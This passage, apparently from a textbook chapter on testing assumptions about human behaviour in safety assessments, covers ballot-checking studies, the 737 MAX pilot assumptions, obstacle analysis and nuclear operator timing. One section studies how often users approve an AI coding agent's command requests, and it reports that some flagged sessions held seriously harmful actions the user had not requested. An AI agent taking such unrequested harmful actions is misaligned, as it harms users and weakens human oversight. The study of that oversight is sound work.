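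A supplier that develops a steering controller out of context has to assume an ASIL before it knows which car the controller will go in. It might choose ASIL C because it judges that most drivers could correct an unwanted turn of the wheel. A car with quicker steering gives drivers less time to react, so it may need ASIL D. The carmaker's engineers will notice this if they analyse the failure themselves, but the letter on the data sheet doesn't show that the supplier's choice depends on how fast drivers react.

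## Measuring whether people behave as assumed

A carmaker can test in a simulator how quickly drivers correct an unwanted turn of the wheel, and a hospital can hold night drills for its security officer. Such tests replace guesses about people with evidence, but the right test depends on why people might not do what the assessment assumes.

### Three ways an assumption can be unrealistic

Some assumptions require operators to do things that people cannot do. The security officer who was supposed to read 40,000 log entries a day would have failed however conscientious he was. An experimenter can identify such assumptions by asking willing people to do the task and seeing whether they succeed.

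Other assumptions require people to do things they can do but predictably don't, such as keeping their logins to themselves. To test these assumptions, the experimenter has to watch people who don't know which part of their behaviour is being measured. Asking volunteers to perform the task is the wrong test, because nobody prompts them in ordinary work.

An assumption about people may also hold only in conditions different from those in which the system will be used. The well-behaved users assumed for Windows 2000 may have existed in closed offices, but not on the internet. Even a careful study of typical people can give the wrong answer if it doesn't reproduce the system's actual conditions of use.

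### How a small failure rate changes the risk

Let A stand for the event that people behave as assumed during one use of the system. Then

P(harm) = P(A) P(harm | A) + P(not A) P(harm | not A)

An assessment that takes the assumption as true estimates only P(harm | A), the probability of harm when people behave as assumed. The overall probability of harm also depends on how often people behave differently and how likely harm is when they do.

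Take the hospital's rule of calling the personnel department back after a telephone request for a new account, with invented figures. When the administrator does so, 1 request in 10,000 still ends with an account for an impostor. She skips the call for 2% of requests, and 10% of those come from impostors. That is a high proportion, but impostors are the callers most likely to press her to hurry. The probability of harm is

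0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002098

or about 1 in 480. This is 21 times the rate that the hospital would have claimed if it had assumed that she always called back.

More than 95% of the risk comes from the 2% of requests for which she skips the call. If the hospital made the call-back procedure ten times as reliable, the overall risk would fall only from about 1 in 480 to 1 in 500. If she skipped half as many calls, it would fall to about 1 in 910.

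To keep the true rate within twice the claimed one, she could skip the call only about once in 1,000 requests. To be 95% confident that she skips it less often than that, the hospital would need to observe about 3,000 requests without a single skipped call, which would take almost six years at ten new accounts a week. It takes far fewer observations to show that an assumption is badly wrong, and five skipped calls in the first fifty requests would be enough here.

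The probability of harm when the assumption fails can also change even if her behaviour stays the same. If criminals learned that she skips the call on Friday afternoons, and half of the unverified requests came from them, the overall risk would rise to about 1 in 100.

### Voters who don't check their ballots

Elections with *ballot-marking devices* depend on the assumption that millions of untrained voters will notice and report a misprinted ballot. The voter chooses candidates on a touch screen, the device prints a paper ballot, and the voter puts the paper into a scanner. If malicious software prints a different candidate, a later recount of the paper won't reveal it, because the paper itself is wrong and only the voter knows what she chose.

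Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, tested this assumption with 241 participants. In 2019 they ran a mock polling place for three days at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They described it as a study of a new voting machine's usability and did not mention security. Participants voted in 13 races from the city's real 2018 midterm ballot, on machines programmed to change one race on every printout.

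An observer noted whether each participant examined the printout for at least two seconds. The researchers also recorded who told a poll worker about an error, and who correctly identified the changed race in an exit survey. Of the 91 participants who received no special help, 40% looked at the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker. The other participants were in six groups, each with a different intervention.

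| Intervention | Participants | Looked at the printout | Identified the error in the survey | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 39.7% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| At the scanner, a poll worker says that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| At the scanner, a poll worker asks whether the voter has reviewed each selection | 31 | 38.7% | 19.4% | 12.9% |
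| List of candidates to vote for, and the statement about the official record | 13 | 100.0% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| List of candidates to vote for, and the question about reviewing | 21 | 95.2% | 71.4% | 85.7% |

The sign and the early reminder made no significant difference, and 11 of the 30 people in the group with the sign never noticed it. Speaking to voters after the ballot had printed worked better. The group that had both a list and a question at the scanner did best, with 18 of 21 people reporting the error. In a group that small, one person changes the percentage by almost five points.

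Counting only how many people look at a printout can make a failing safeguard appear to work. In the group that heard about the official record, nearly everyone looked, but only 4 of 25 reported the error. Careful checking takes longer than two seconds, and across the groups with usable timings, participants who noticed the change typically took 114 seconds between printing and scanning, compared with 32 seconds for the others.

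These results alone don't show whether voters can't find errors or don't try. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) found that voters mostly can verify their ballots but mostly don't. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum et al., 2022), participants who were required to compare altered ballots with the list they had voted from made 4 errors in 1,440 contests. At a real polling place, however, Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks found that half the voters didn't inspect their ballots at all, according to Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*. The rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests, or about a fifth of a second per contest.

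Voters' failure to check is therefore mainly avoidable, but predictable. However, the participants with the near-perfect score had a list to compare with the ballot, while most of the voters in Ann Arbor had only their memories. Of the 44 who mentioned a discrepancy in the survey, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves. A voter who can't remember whom she chose for a minor office may be unable to find the error even if she reads every line.

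The researchers also generated the Ann Arbor lists at random, and people may check more carefully when they are instructed to vote for strangers. Eight of the 34 participants who received a list departed from it, and only one of those eight noticed the change. Bernhard and colleagues recommend only tentatively that voters bring their own lists, because they didn't test this.

The weakness of mock elections is that nobody's vote counts. People might check more carefully when the result matters, or less carefully when there is a queue behind them. The participants were also better educated than American voters in general. However, the observations from the real polling place are close to the library results on whether people look at all.

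How much checking is enough depends on what election officials will do with the complaints. Bernhard and colleagues give a formula for this. Let m be the winner's margin as a share of all votes, and d the share of altered ballots that voters detect, report and correct. If an attack has changed the result, the share of voters who complain should be at least

m × d / [2(1 − d)]

In an election with 100,000 votes and a margin of 500, an attacker has to switch 250 votes without the voters noticing. If voters catch 6.6% of the changes, the attacker must alter about 268 ballots to get 250 past them, and about 18 people complain. If voters catch 86%, the attacker must alter almost 1,800 ballots, and more than 1,500 people complain.

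Officials could easily dismiss 18 complaints in 100,000, because they can't tell whether a particular voter is right, mistaken or lying. If they would rerun the election only after 1% of voters had complained, voters would have to catch more than 80% of the changes. If complaints from 0.1% of voters were enough to trigger an investigation, voters would still have to catch 29%, about twice the rate that spoken reminders achieved without a list. The formula also favors the defenders by assuming that the attacker picks his victims at random. He could instead pick people who leave races blank, if they check less carefully.

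### Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

Voters fail in ordinary conditions that anyone can observe. Responses to emergencies are harder to measure because emergencies are rare and experimenters have to recreate them. Boeing tested how pilots would respond to a fault in its 737 MAX, but its tests left out many of the effects the fault would have in the cockpit.

During manual flight with the flaps retracted, the aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A false reading from one of the two sensors was enough to activate it.

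The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this danger. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made, based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
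- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls, for instance by adjusting the stabiliser.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models. Based on them, it classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Because the classification determined how strict the safety requirements were, an assumption about pilots lowered the standard that the equipment had to meet. Similarly, a carmaker's estimate of drivers' reactions can lower an ASIL.

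To check the classification, Boeing had pilots fly an engineering simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would have moved it. They could see the trim wheel turning, feel the force on the control column and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing simulated only the movement, not a cause such as a false sensor reading, so the pilots didn't have to deal with the other warnings a false reading would have set off.

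The crew of Lion Air flight 610 had to deal with several problems at once on 29 October 2018. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right. At take-off the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected it, and it happened again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted them, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully correct the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

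On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the sensors differed by about 59°. That crew had the same warnings and a general caution alert. The captain only partly corrected the first movement. After the second, the pilots discussed the switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and, judging by the flight data, used them. This was part of the correct procedure, but the nose was still trimmed downwards, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the motor briefly responded to the pilots' commands, which suggests that the switches were on again. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

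On the flight before the first accident, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, but without the immediate, practised response that Boeing's assessment assumed. They corrected several movements before switching off the motor, then switched it on again, saw the problem return, switched it off for good and continued by hand. The NTSB concluded that the crews on all three flights had responded differently from one another and from the assumptions.

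Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but they show that an assessor couldn't treat a prompt, correct response as certain. Boeing's simulator test provided evidence about P(A) when the stabiliser moves and nothing else is wrong, but the aircraft's safety depended on P(A) when the stabiliser moves during a stall warning and the instruments conflict. The NTSB drew its conclusions from preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that training, operation and the pilots' earlier experience can also affect how people respond. Its criticism of the test doesn't depend on how much each of these factors contributed.

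In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to redo its 737 MAX assessments to account for every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also asked the FAA to require the same of other manufacturers of large passenger aircraft, to inform foreign regulators, and to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and include those methods in its rules and guidance. The last two recommendations were to develop design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require aircraft to have such systems.

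### What American certification guidance requires

The FAA's revised general rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires aircraft manufacturers to give the crew the information they need to correct an unsafe condition in time, and to design controls and warnings to minimise dangerous errors. The accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, explains how to show compliance. A manufacturer whose analysis relies on the crew's response should verify that the aircraft provides the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the necessary action in time.

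The manufacturer should consult pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists about this, and consider what happens if the crew act wrongly, late or not at all. In complex situations, it may have to confirm the specialists' judgement in a simulator or in flight. If the crew can't do what is necessary, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The guidance also warns against using a crew's response as a substitute for proper design. The manufacturer should justify all its assumptions. If it can't validate a critical one, it should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption.

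The FAA doesn't ask for the probability that a crew will fail, because it says such estimates are "not currently considered feasible". If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer may treat the corrective action as done. This amounts to setting P(A) to 1 once the specialists are satisfied. The car standard ISO 26262, by contrast, gives percentages for drivers.

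Few crews ever experience a particular emergency, so a figure such as 97% might be little better than a guess, even though it looks like data. But treating the action as certain assigns it a probability of 1, the most favourable assumption possible. The requirement to examine late and missing responses reduces this danger, because the manufacturer must consider P(harm | not A) even though nobody has estimated P(not A).

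How much the new guidance would have helped with MCAS depends on the test. Boeing had already put pilots in a simulator, and a second test with the same incomplete scenario would have been no better. The choice of pilots also matters, because a test pilot who expects a fault may recognise it sooner than an airline crew on a routine flight. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) addresses which pilots should represent real crews. In Europe, a certification memorandum summarised in ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* offers manufacturers a structured method for validating their assumptions about crews.

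Work on the alerts themselves has been slower. In October 2024, five years after the NTSB's recommendations, a subcommittee advising the FAA (2024) reported that a planned project on design standards for new alerting systems still had no confirmed funding.

### How often users approve an AI agent's requests

Pilots rarely face the emergencies that assessments assume they can handle, whereas people who work with AI agents have to make the same small safety decision dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running commands that the user hasn't already allowed. This safeguard relies on the user to read each request and refuse the dangerous ones.

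Anthropic has published two figures for how often users give approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) reports 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate partly to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The increase doesn't show that users became more careless, because the people still answering requests in the summer may have been a different group. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced on 24 March that customers could begin to let an automatic classifier make these decisions. The percentages also leave out requests that users never saw. By August, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.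 The assumption that a person reviews each command is false for those sessions.

Anthropic also ran a trial that measured attention more directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable.

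People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An estimate from a short usability test would therefore have been about three times too high for someone at the end of a working day.

The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic designed the trial and used the result to justify replacing the user's approval with the classifier's by default in its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. A programmer with access to her company's live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was watching, which usually makes people more careful.

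### What an approval rate cannot show

The 97% figure sounds like evidence that people approve whatever appears on the screen. It could equally describe perfect judgement, if exactly 3% of the requests deserved refusal and users refused those. Four unknown quantities are easy to run together here, and an equation separates them:

r = q × h + (1 − q) × f

Here r is the share of all requests that users refuse, and q is the share that deserve refusal. Users refuse a share h of the requests that deserve it and a share f of the harmless ones. An approval rate of 97% means that r is 3%, but it does not determine q, h or f. The table shows four hypothetical cases in which users approve 9,700 of 10,000 requests.

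| Requests that deserved refusal | Of these, refused | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 41 | 259 | 259 |
| 10 | 1 | 299 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 0 | 1,700 |

Users catch every dangerous request in the first row. They catch about the same share as the testers did in the second row and a slightly smaller share in the third, yet the second row has almost 29 times as many dangerous approvals as the third. An approval rate can prove inattention only if many of the requests are known to have been bad. For example, if 2,000 requests deserved refusal and users refused 300 requests in total, they caught at most 15% of the bad ones.

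The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison between requests and plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes for whole tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They may, but a plan can be unsatisfactory in many ways unrelated to danger, so users would probably reject plans more often than requests even if they read both with equal care.

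Planting a dangerous command solves part of the problem, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Bernhard and colleagues did the same when they altered every ballot. This method measures h, at least for obvious dangers, but it can't measure q, which depends on what the agent attempts in real use. To estimate q, someone would have to judge a random sample of real requests without regard to what the user decided.

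Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026, but only ones that its safety systems had already flagged, so the results don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

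A hospital that requires a second person to approve every new account could test that approver in the same way. If she approves 99% of requests, she may be signing without reading, or the administrator may simply make few mistakes. To find out, the security officer could mix twenty requests for fictitious employees in with the real ones over several months, including some at the end of long shifts, and make sure that no account would open even if she approved it. If she refused all twenty, the officer could still be 95% confident only that she catches more than about 86% of such requests.

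## Repairing an assumption that people will not meet

An author who learns that an assumption about people is false has to change the product, the task or the claim. For example, one assumption in the network device profile is that administrators regularly install updates. Suppose the gateway's developer states this more precisely as "the administrator installs every security update within a week of its release", and the hospital's records show that its administrator installed 3 of last year's 20 updates late. The right remedy depends on why she was late.

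### Finding out how the assumption can fail

*Obstacle analysis* is one way to answer that question. It belongs to goal-oriented requirements engineering, in which engineers start from what a whole system should achieve and divide it into goals that a single *agent* (a person, device or program) can meet. A goal for the new software is a requirement, and a goal for an agent in its environment is an assumption. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), van Lamsweerde and Letier point out that nobody can, in general, enforce such assumptions. They find that first drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal. One of their examples is a journal's reviewing system whose designers assume that reviewers are reliable.

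The engineer negates the assumption and looks for conditions that would make the negation true. Let A be the assumption and D everything she knows about the setting. A condition O is an *obstacle* to A if

O, D ⊢ not A

and O is consistent with D, which means that it could actually happen.

For the gateway, the negation is that a week after some update is released, the administrator still hasn't installed it. The engineer works backwards from what installation requires. The administrator has to know about the update, be at work and have an hour when she can interrupt remote access, and the update has to run on the hospital's model. So the obstacles include a notice that goes to a former employee's address, a two-week holiday without a deputy, departments that won't agree to an interruption, and an update that fails, so that she goes back to the old version. A week-long lock on her account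 would also make the negation true, but the engineer can rule it out if the gateway unlocks accounts after an hour.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also provide checklists of common errors, such as forgetting information, drawing a wrong conclusion from it, or confusing two similar objects. For example, an administrator with two gateways might update one twice and believe she had updated both.

A list of obstacles is complete if the assumption must hold whenever none of them occurs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier use the aircraft that aquaplaned to show that completeness depends on what the engineers know. The aircraft's wheels don't turn on the runway if they aren't out, are blocked or are aquaplaning, but this list is complete only if the engineers also know that the wheels turn in every other case, which they may be able to establish from physics. For the administrator, they would have to know that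 she installs an update whenever she knows about it, is at work, has a free hour and has a working file. She may still put it off because the last update broke something. A list of obstacles for a person therefore always needs an entry for the times when the person could have done the task and didn't.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried the method on the London ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in the autumn of 1992. The obstacles they identified covered the problems in both failures, and many others that could have occurred but didn't. However, they built their model from the official inquiry's report on the failures, so this is only weak evidence that engineers would have found the same obstacles beforehand.

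### Choosing a resolution

Once the engineer has listed the obstacles, she considers what to do about each one. The table shows how six of van Lamsweerde and Letier's options apply to late updates.

| Resolution | What it means | For the gateway's updates | What the hospital then relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign the task to another agent | Somebody or something else becomes responsible | The gateway installs updates itself at night | The developer releasing updates that work |
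| Prevent the obstacle | Add a goal that the obstacle never occurs | The hospital names a deputy before every holiday | A deputy who knows how to install updates |
| Weaken the goal | Reword it so that it allows for the obstacle | "Within a week, if the hospital can interrupt remote access that week" | Somebody arranging interruptions |
| Restore the goal | If the obstacle occurs, make the goal true again soon | On the eighth day the gateway alerts the security officer, who has the update installed within two days | The officer acting on the alert |
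| Reduce the harm | Limit the consequences while the obstacle lasts | The gateway switches off the function that has the flaw | Doctors managing without that function |
| Accept the risk | Do nothing | The hospital notes that some updates are late | Late updates staying rare and harmless |

Weakening a goal affects the goals that depend on it. If the administrator no longer has to install updates in weeks when the hospital cannot interrupt remote access, then either somebody must arrange an interruption every week or the hospital must stop claiming that it closes known flaws within a week. Van Lamsweerde and Letier require the engineer to apply the new wording throughout the structure of goals, which makes this choice explicit.

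The weaker way to reduce the harm is to achieve part of the original goal, for instance by making the administrator report a delay and name a new date. The stronger way is to give up the original goal but still achieve the purpose behind it. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's example, water enters a mine faster than the pump can remove it. An alarm sounds and the miners leave, so nobody drowns even though the mine floods. Switching off the faulty function is also the stronger way, because the flaw remains but attackers can't reach it.

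The engineer can also change the setting to remove the obstacle. Ambulance crews in London sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the dispatch system had allocated, which they could do because the order sent to the station named the location of the incident. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest leaving the location out of the order and showing it only on a terminal in the allocated ambulance. The hospital could run two gateways side by side, so that the administrator can update one while doctors use the other and no department has to agree to an interruption. Fines and rewards are another option, but they only make an obstacle less frequent.

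Van Lamsweerde and Letier leave the choice between resolutions to an analysis of risks and costs. Even rough figures can help. Suppose the three late updates were 40 days overdue on average, for a total of 120 overdue days a year. A reminder that prevented one of the three delays would leave 80 overdue days. An officer who always stepped in on the eighth day and had the update installed two days later would leave 6. Restoring the goal is better here because most of the harm comes from a few very long delays.

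Each resolution can introduce new obstacles, so the engineer has to repeat the analysis. The deputy may be ill, or the officer's alerts may go to an address that nobody reads. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also advise against choosing a resolution too early, since an obstacle may turn out to affect other goals. For example, an administrator without a deputy can't close the accounts of people who resign while she is away, so a deputy may have value that the figures for updates don't measure.

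### Assuming less about the user

Obstacle analysis relies heavily on engineers to think of what people might do wrong. For security protocols, a program can do part of this search. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, such as the steps for logging in to a bank, and analysts have usually modelled the human user as another computer that follows every step. Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, replaced this user with fallible ones and reanalysed several protocols with Tamarin, an automatic verification tool.

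They call a user *infallible* if he never departs from the protocol, and they count any departure as an error, whatever the reason for it. An analyst can make an infallible user fallible by adding particular slips, such as skipping a check. Basin and colleagues mainly worked from the other end. They started with an *untrained* user, who knows nothing about the protocol and may do whatever an attacker tells him, and then added simple rules that he always obeys:

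- He never reveals a certain kind of information, such as a private key.
- He reveals a certain kind of information, such as a password, only to one designated recipient over a confidential channel.
- He never accepts a certain kind of information, such as a link to a software update.
- He compares any message of a certain kind with what he knew at the start, such as the details of a payment he wrote down.

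Basin and colleagues studied six protocols that use a phone to identify a user to a server. In each case the attacker controls the user's computer, while only the user has access to the phone. The table shows whether the server can be sure that an order, such as a bank transfer, came from the user. Most of the protocols didn't originally cover this, so the researchers extended them.

| Protocol | Infallible user | Untrained user | Rule that makes it secure |
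|---|---|---|---|
| Phoolproof | Secure | Secure | None needed |
| Cronto, Google 2-Step, one-time password by text message | Secure | Attack found | Compare the order |
| MP-Auth, with an "OK" button | Secure | Attack found | No combination of the four rules |
| MP-Auth, with a verification code | Secure | Attack found | Compare the order |
| Sound-Proof | Impossible | Impossible | None |

The two versions of MP-Auth differ in one step. In the original, the phone displays the order that the server received, and the user presses "OK" if it is correct. An untrained user presses "OK" without reading, so the attacker can substitute his own order. The comparison rule doesn't help, because in the model a user who follows it can still ignore the message altogether and press "OK". Basin and colleagues therefore had the phone display a fresh code beside the order and made the user type it in. The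 user has to read the message to get the code, and if he follows the rule, he then compares the order too, but an untrained user copies the code without checking the order.

With Phoolproof, the user enters the order on the phone itself, and the phone signs it. The attacker's computer can't alter a signed order, so the user doesn't need to check it. But the researchers also tested whether the server can verify that the user has recently taken part in a login. Phoolproof failed this test even with an infallible user, because an attacker can reuse a password that the user typed into the computer earlier. Three of the other protocols passed even with an untrained user.

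The comparison rule requires users to do much the same thing that voters in Ann Arbor mostly failed to do with their printed ballots. A proof that a protocol is secure for people who compare is therefore not very reassuring, though it identifies exactly which behaviour an experimenter should measure. The result for Phoolproof is more useful because it doesn't depend on the rule, but it establishes only that the user sent the order. The proof remains correct even if a caller persuades the user to enter a transfer to a criminal's account, because the user really did send that order to the server.

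The models also make people more consistent than they are, since the user never misapplies a rule. Basin and colleagues think a realistic model would combine rules with occasional slips, but this would greatly increase the number of behaviours the tool has to search. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* (2022) arranges human threats in a lattice that analysts can extend, but any error that nobody has added to the model still goes unexamined.

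### Assuming only that people avoid accidents

An untrained user would be a poor model of the other drivers around a self-driving car. If they might do anything at all, the car could be safe only by keeping a very large distance from everyone. A model trained on recorded driving would allow the car to go closer, but might not include behaviour that was missing from the recordings. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, looked for a smaller set of assumptions that would still support a proof of safety. Their human driver can have any destination and almost any style of driving, provided that she meets three conditions:

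- She puts avoiding a collision above everything else.
- She allows for the possibility that the robot car will take its *backup action*, such as braking gently in a straight line.
- If she can't guarantee that she will avoid a collision, she takes some action from a known set, such as braking at or above a certain rate while steering within certain limits.

An ordinary controller steers the robot car towards its destination, and a *shield* can override the controller. Before each action, the shield calculates a range that includes every position the two cars could reach if the robot took that action and then braked, while the driver took any of the actions in the set. The shield allows the action if no position in this range is a collision and both cars always come to rest; otherwise, it makes the robot brake.

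Inala and colleagues prove that a car that starts from a safe state of rest will never collide with a driver who meets the conditions. They call this "safety modulo fault", but they don't mean that a driver who fails to meet the conditions is to blame for an accident. The designer is responsible for choosing conditions that reasonable drivers meet.

These assumptions let the car cross a junction ahead of a driver who would only have to brake slightly, whereas a car that treated that driver as an adversary would have to wait. They also let the designer use almost any controller. Inala and colleagues used one that ignored other drivers completely, and they relied on the shield to prevent collisions.

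With simulated drivers, the shielded car never collided, and it reached its destination much sooner than a car with a hand-made controller designed to avoid people. The researchers then had 18 people drive the other car with a keyboard, asking them to put safety first but to try hard to arrive before the robot. The shielded car was again faster than the car with the hand-made controller, but this time it was somewhat less safe.

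If the software matched the proof, these collisions mean some people did not meet the conditions. The researchers had tuned the settings to be as aggressive as the simulated drivers allowed, and they suggest more cautious settings based on data from real people. For example, the designer could allow for drivers who brake more gently, which would make the robot give way more often. People at a keyboard aren't in physical danger, so they may have taken more risks than they would on a road.

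The gateway's developer could make a similarly modest assumption about updates. Suppose the gateway warns the hospital's staff for a week that it will close remote access on Friday unless somebody installs the update. The developer needs to assume only that someone at the hospital wants remote access enough to install it. If nobody installs it, the gateway closes remote access, and attackers on the internet can't use the flaw to reach the network.

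### Giving operators credit only when there is time to spare

Nuclear engineers rely on operators only under conditions that allow for delay. In a safety analysis, an operator's action receives *credit* if the analyst may count on it. The plant has to be safe without any action that doesn't receive credit.

The simplest rule is a fixed waiting period. According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at ONR, the British nuclear regulator, a plant should need no operator action for about 30 minutes after operators receive an indication that protective action is necessary. Faults that need a faster response require automatic protection. ONR also quotes international guidance that gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for those elsewhere in the plant. Analysts use this waiting period in the conservative analysis of accidents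 that a plant's design must withstand. When they estimate overall probabilities, they use their best estimate of how long people take.

The American regulator relies more on measurement for actions outside the control room after a fire, such as opening a valve by hand. In NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), the *available time* runs from the signal that an action is necessary to the harm that follows without it. *Diagnosis time* is how long operators take to work out what is wrong and decide what to do. *Implementation time* includes fetching equipment, walking to the place, doing the work and checking the result. The requirement amounts to

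available time − (diagnosis time + implementation time) ≥ margin

The NRC also distinguishes *feasible* actions from *reliable* ones. An action that a crew completes in time on one attempt out of three is feasible but not necessarily reliable. Reliability requires different crews to succeed repeatedly under somewhat varying conditions. Plants show this partly through timed demonstrations, with a time margin to cover what a demonstration can't reproduce. In 2004, a panel of experts estimated how much time various complications would add.

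In an invented example, a fire closes a cooling valve, and a pump will be damaged 40 minutes after the control room receives the signal. Five crews practise opening the valve by hand.

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Available time | 40 |
| Diagnosis, slowest crew | 8 |
| Implementation, slowest crew | 17 |
| Time left over | 15 |
| Margin required | 12 |

The 12-minute margin allows 5 minutes for a detour around smoke, 4 for a stiff valve and 3 for a broken radio. The time left over is larger, so the action receives credit. If the engineers then discovered that the pump would last only 35 minutes, the time left over would fall to 10 minutes and the action would lose its credit, although every crew would still have finished with at least 10 minutes to spare. The plant could install an automatic valve or store the breathing apparatus beside the existing valve. If either change saved 3 minutes, the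 time left over would be 13 minutes and the action would receive credit again. A conservative analysis that used the 60-minute figure would not credit the action in any of these cases.

A fixed period requires no data about crews, and nobody can shorten it with an optimistic estimate. However, it may force a plant to automate a task that people do well. Measured times avoid this problem, but crews in a demonstration usually know which fault to expect, so their diagnosis times are probably too short. A plant can rely less on diagnosis by having crews take certain precautions as soon as they detect a fire, whether or not any equipment has failed.

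The American Nuclear Society has a standard on the same subject. The 1984 edition, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, contained simple timing rules for choosing between an operator and automatic protection early in a design. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate time limits and track them. Tracking is useful because a plant that later moves its equipment or cuts its night shift may no longer have the margin it once demonstrated.

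By these standards, the hospital's plan for cancelling suspicious accounts looks weak, because its one-minute margin wouldn't cover the delay caused by a flat phone battery. But more time wouldn't help if the officer cancelled the wrong account. The international requirements that ONR quotes address this danger separately. Designers must assess how an operator could make an accident worse through a wrong diagnosis or a mistaken action.

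### What the repairs cost

If the gateway installs its own updates, the administrator can no longer forget them, but this creates new risks. A faulty update could cut off remote access at every customer's site on the same night, whereas administrators who install updates on different days would have time to hear of the problem. Someone who stole the developer's signing key could send malicious software to all the gateways at once. And if the downloads stopped without an error message, an administrator who no longer thinks about updates might not notice for months.

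Automation also depends on assumptions, as it did in the aircraft that aquaplaned, so designers have to decide how far people may override it. ONR expect nuclear plants to prevent operators from cancelling a correct automatic safety action, while letting them start one. This protects the plant from operators' mistakes. But a lock that also applies to incorrect actions would stop an operator who was right to intervene. The pilots of the 737 MAX, for example, needed to be able to switch off the motor that was pushing the nose down.

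Closing remote access while an update is overdue protects the records from attackers but also keeps doctors out of them. A doctor at home might be unable to check a patient's allergies at night. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could block the download and wait for the gateway to close.

Time margins and cautious shields make systems slower or more expensive. The hospital could lengthen the delay for new accounts from ten minutes to thirty, which would give the officer plenty of time but would also keep out a replacement doctor who arrives in an emergency. Deputies have to be paid. Accepting the risk costs nothing at first, but van Lamsweerde and Letier reserve it for obstacles without serious consequences, and an unrepaired flaw in an internet-connected device is unlikely to be one.

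The developer can also narrow the claim and leave the system and the people as they are. Suppose the original claim was that attackers can't exploit any flaw for which an update has been available for more than a week. The developer could restrict it to hospitals that have at least two trained administrators and a weekly maintenance hour. This takes the developer almost no work, and the original claim still applies in full to hospitals that meet both conditions. Restricting the claim to "flaws for which the hospital has installed the update" would go too far, because the claim would then be true even of a hospital that never installed any updates.

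Narrowing the claim also helps little if it excludes the conditions in which most customers work, as the assumption about well-behaved users did for Windows 2000. A hospital with a single administrator would at least learn before buying the product that the claim doesn't apply to it, if somebody there reads the restriction.

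## Enforcing assumptions through design, contracts, law and monitoring

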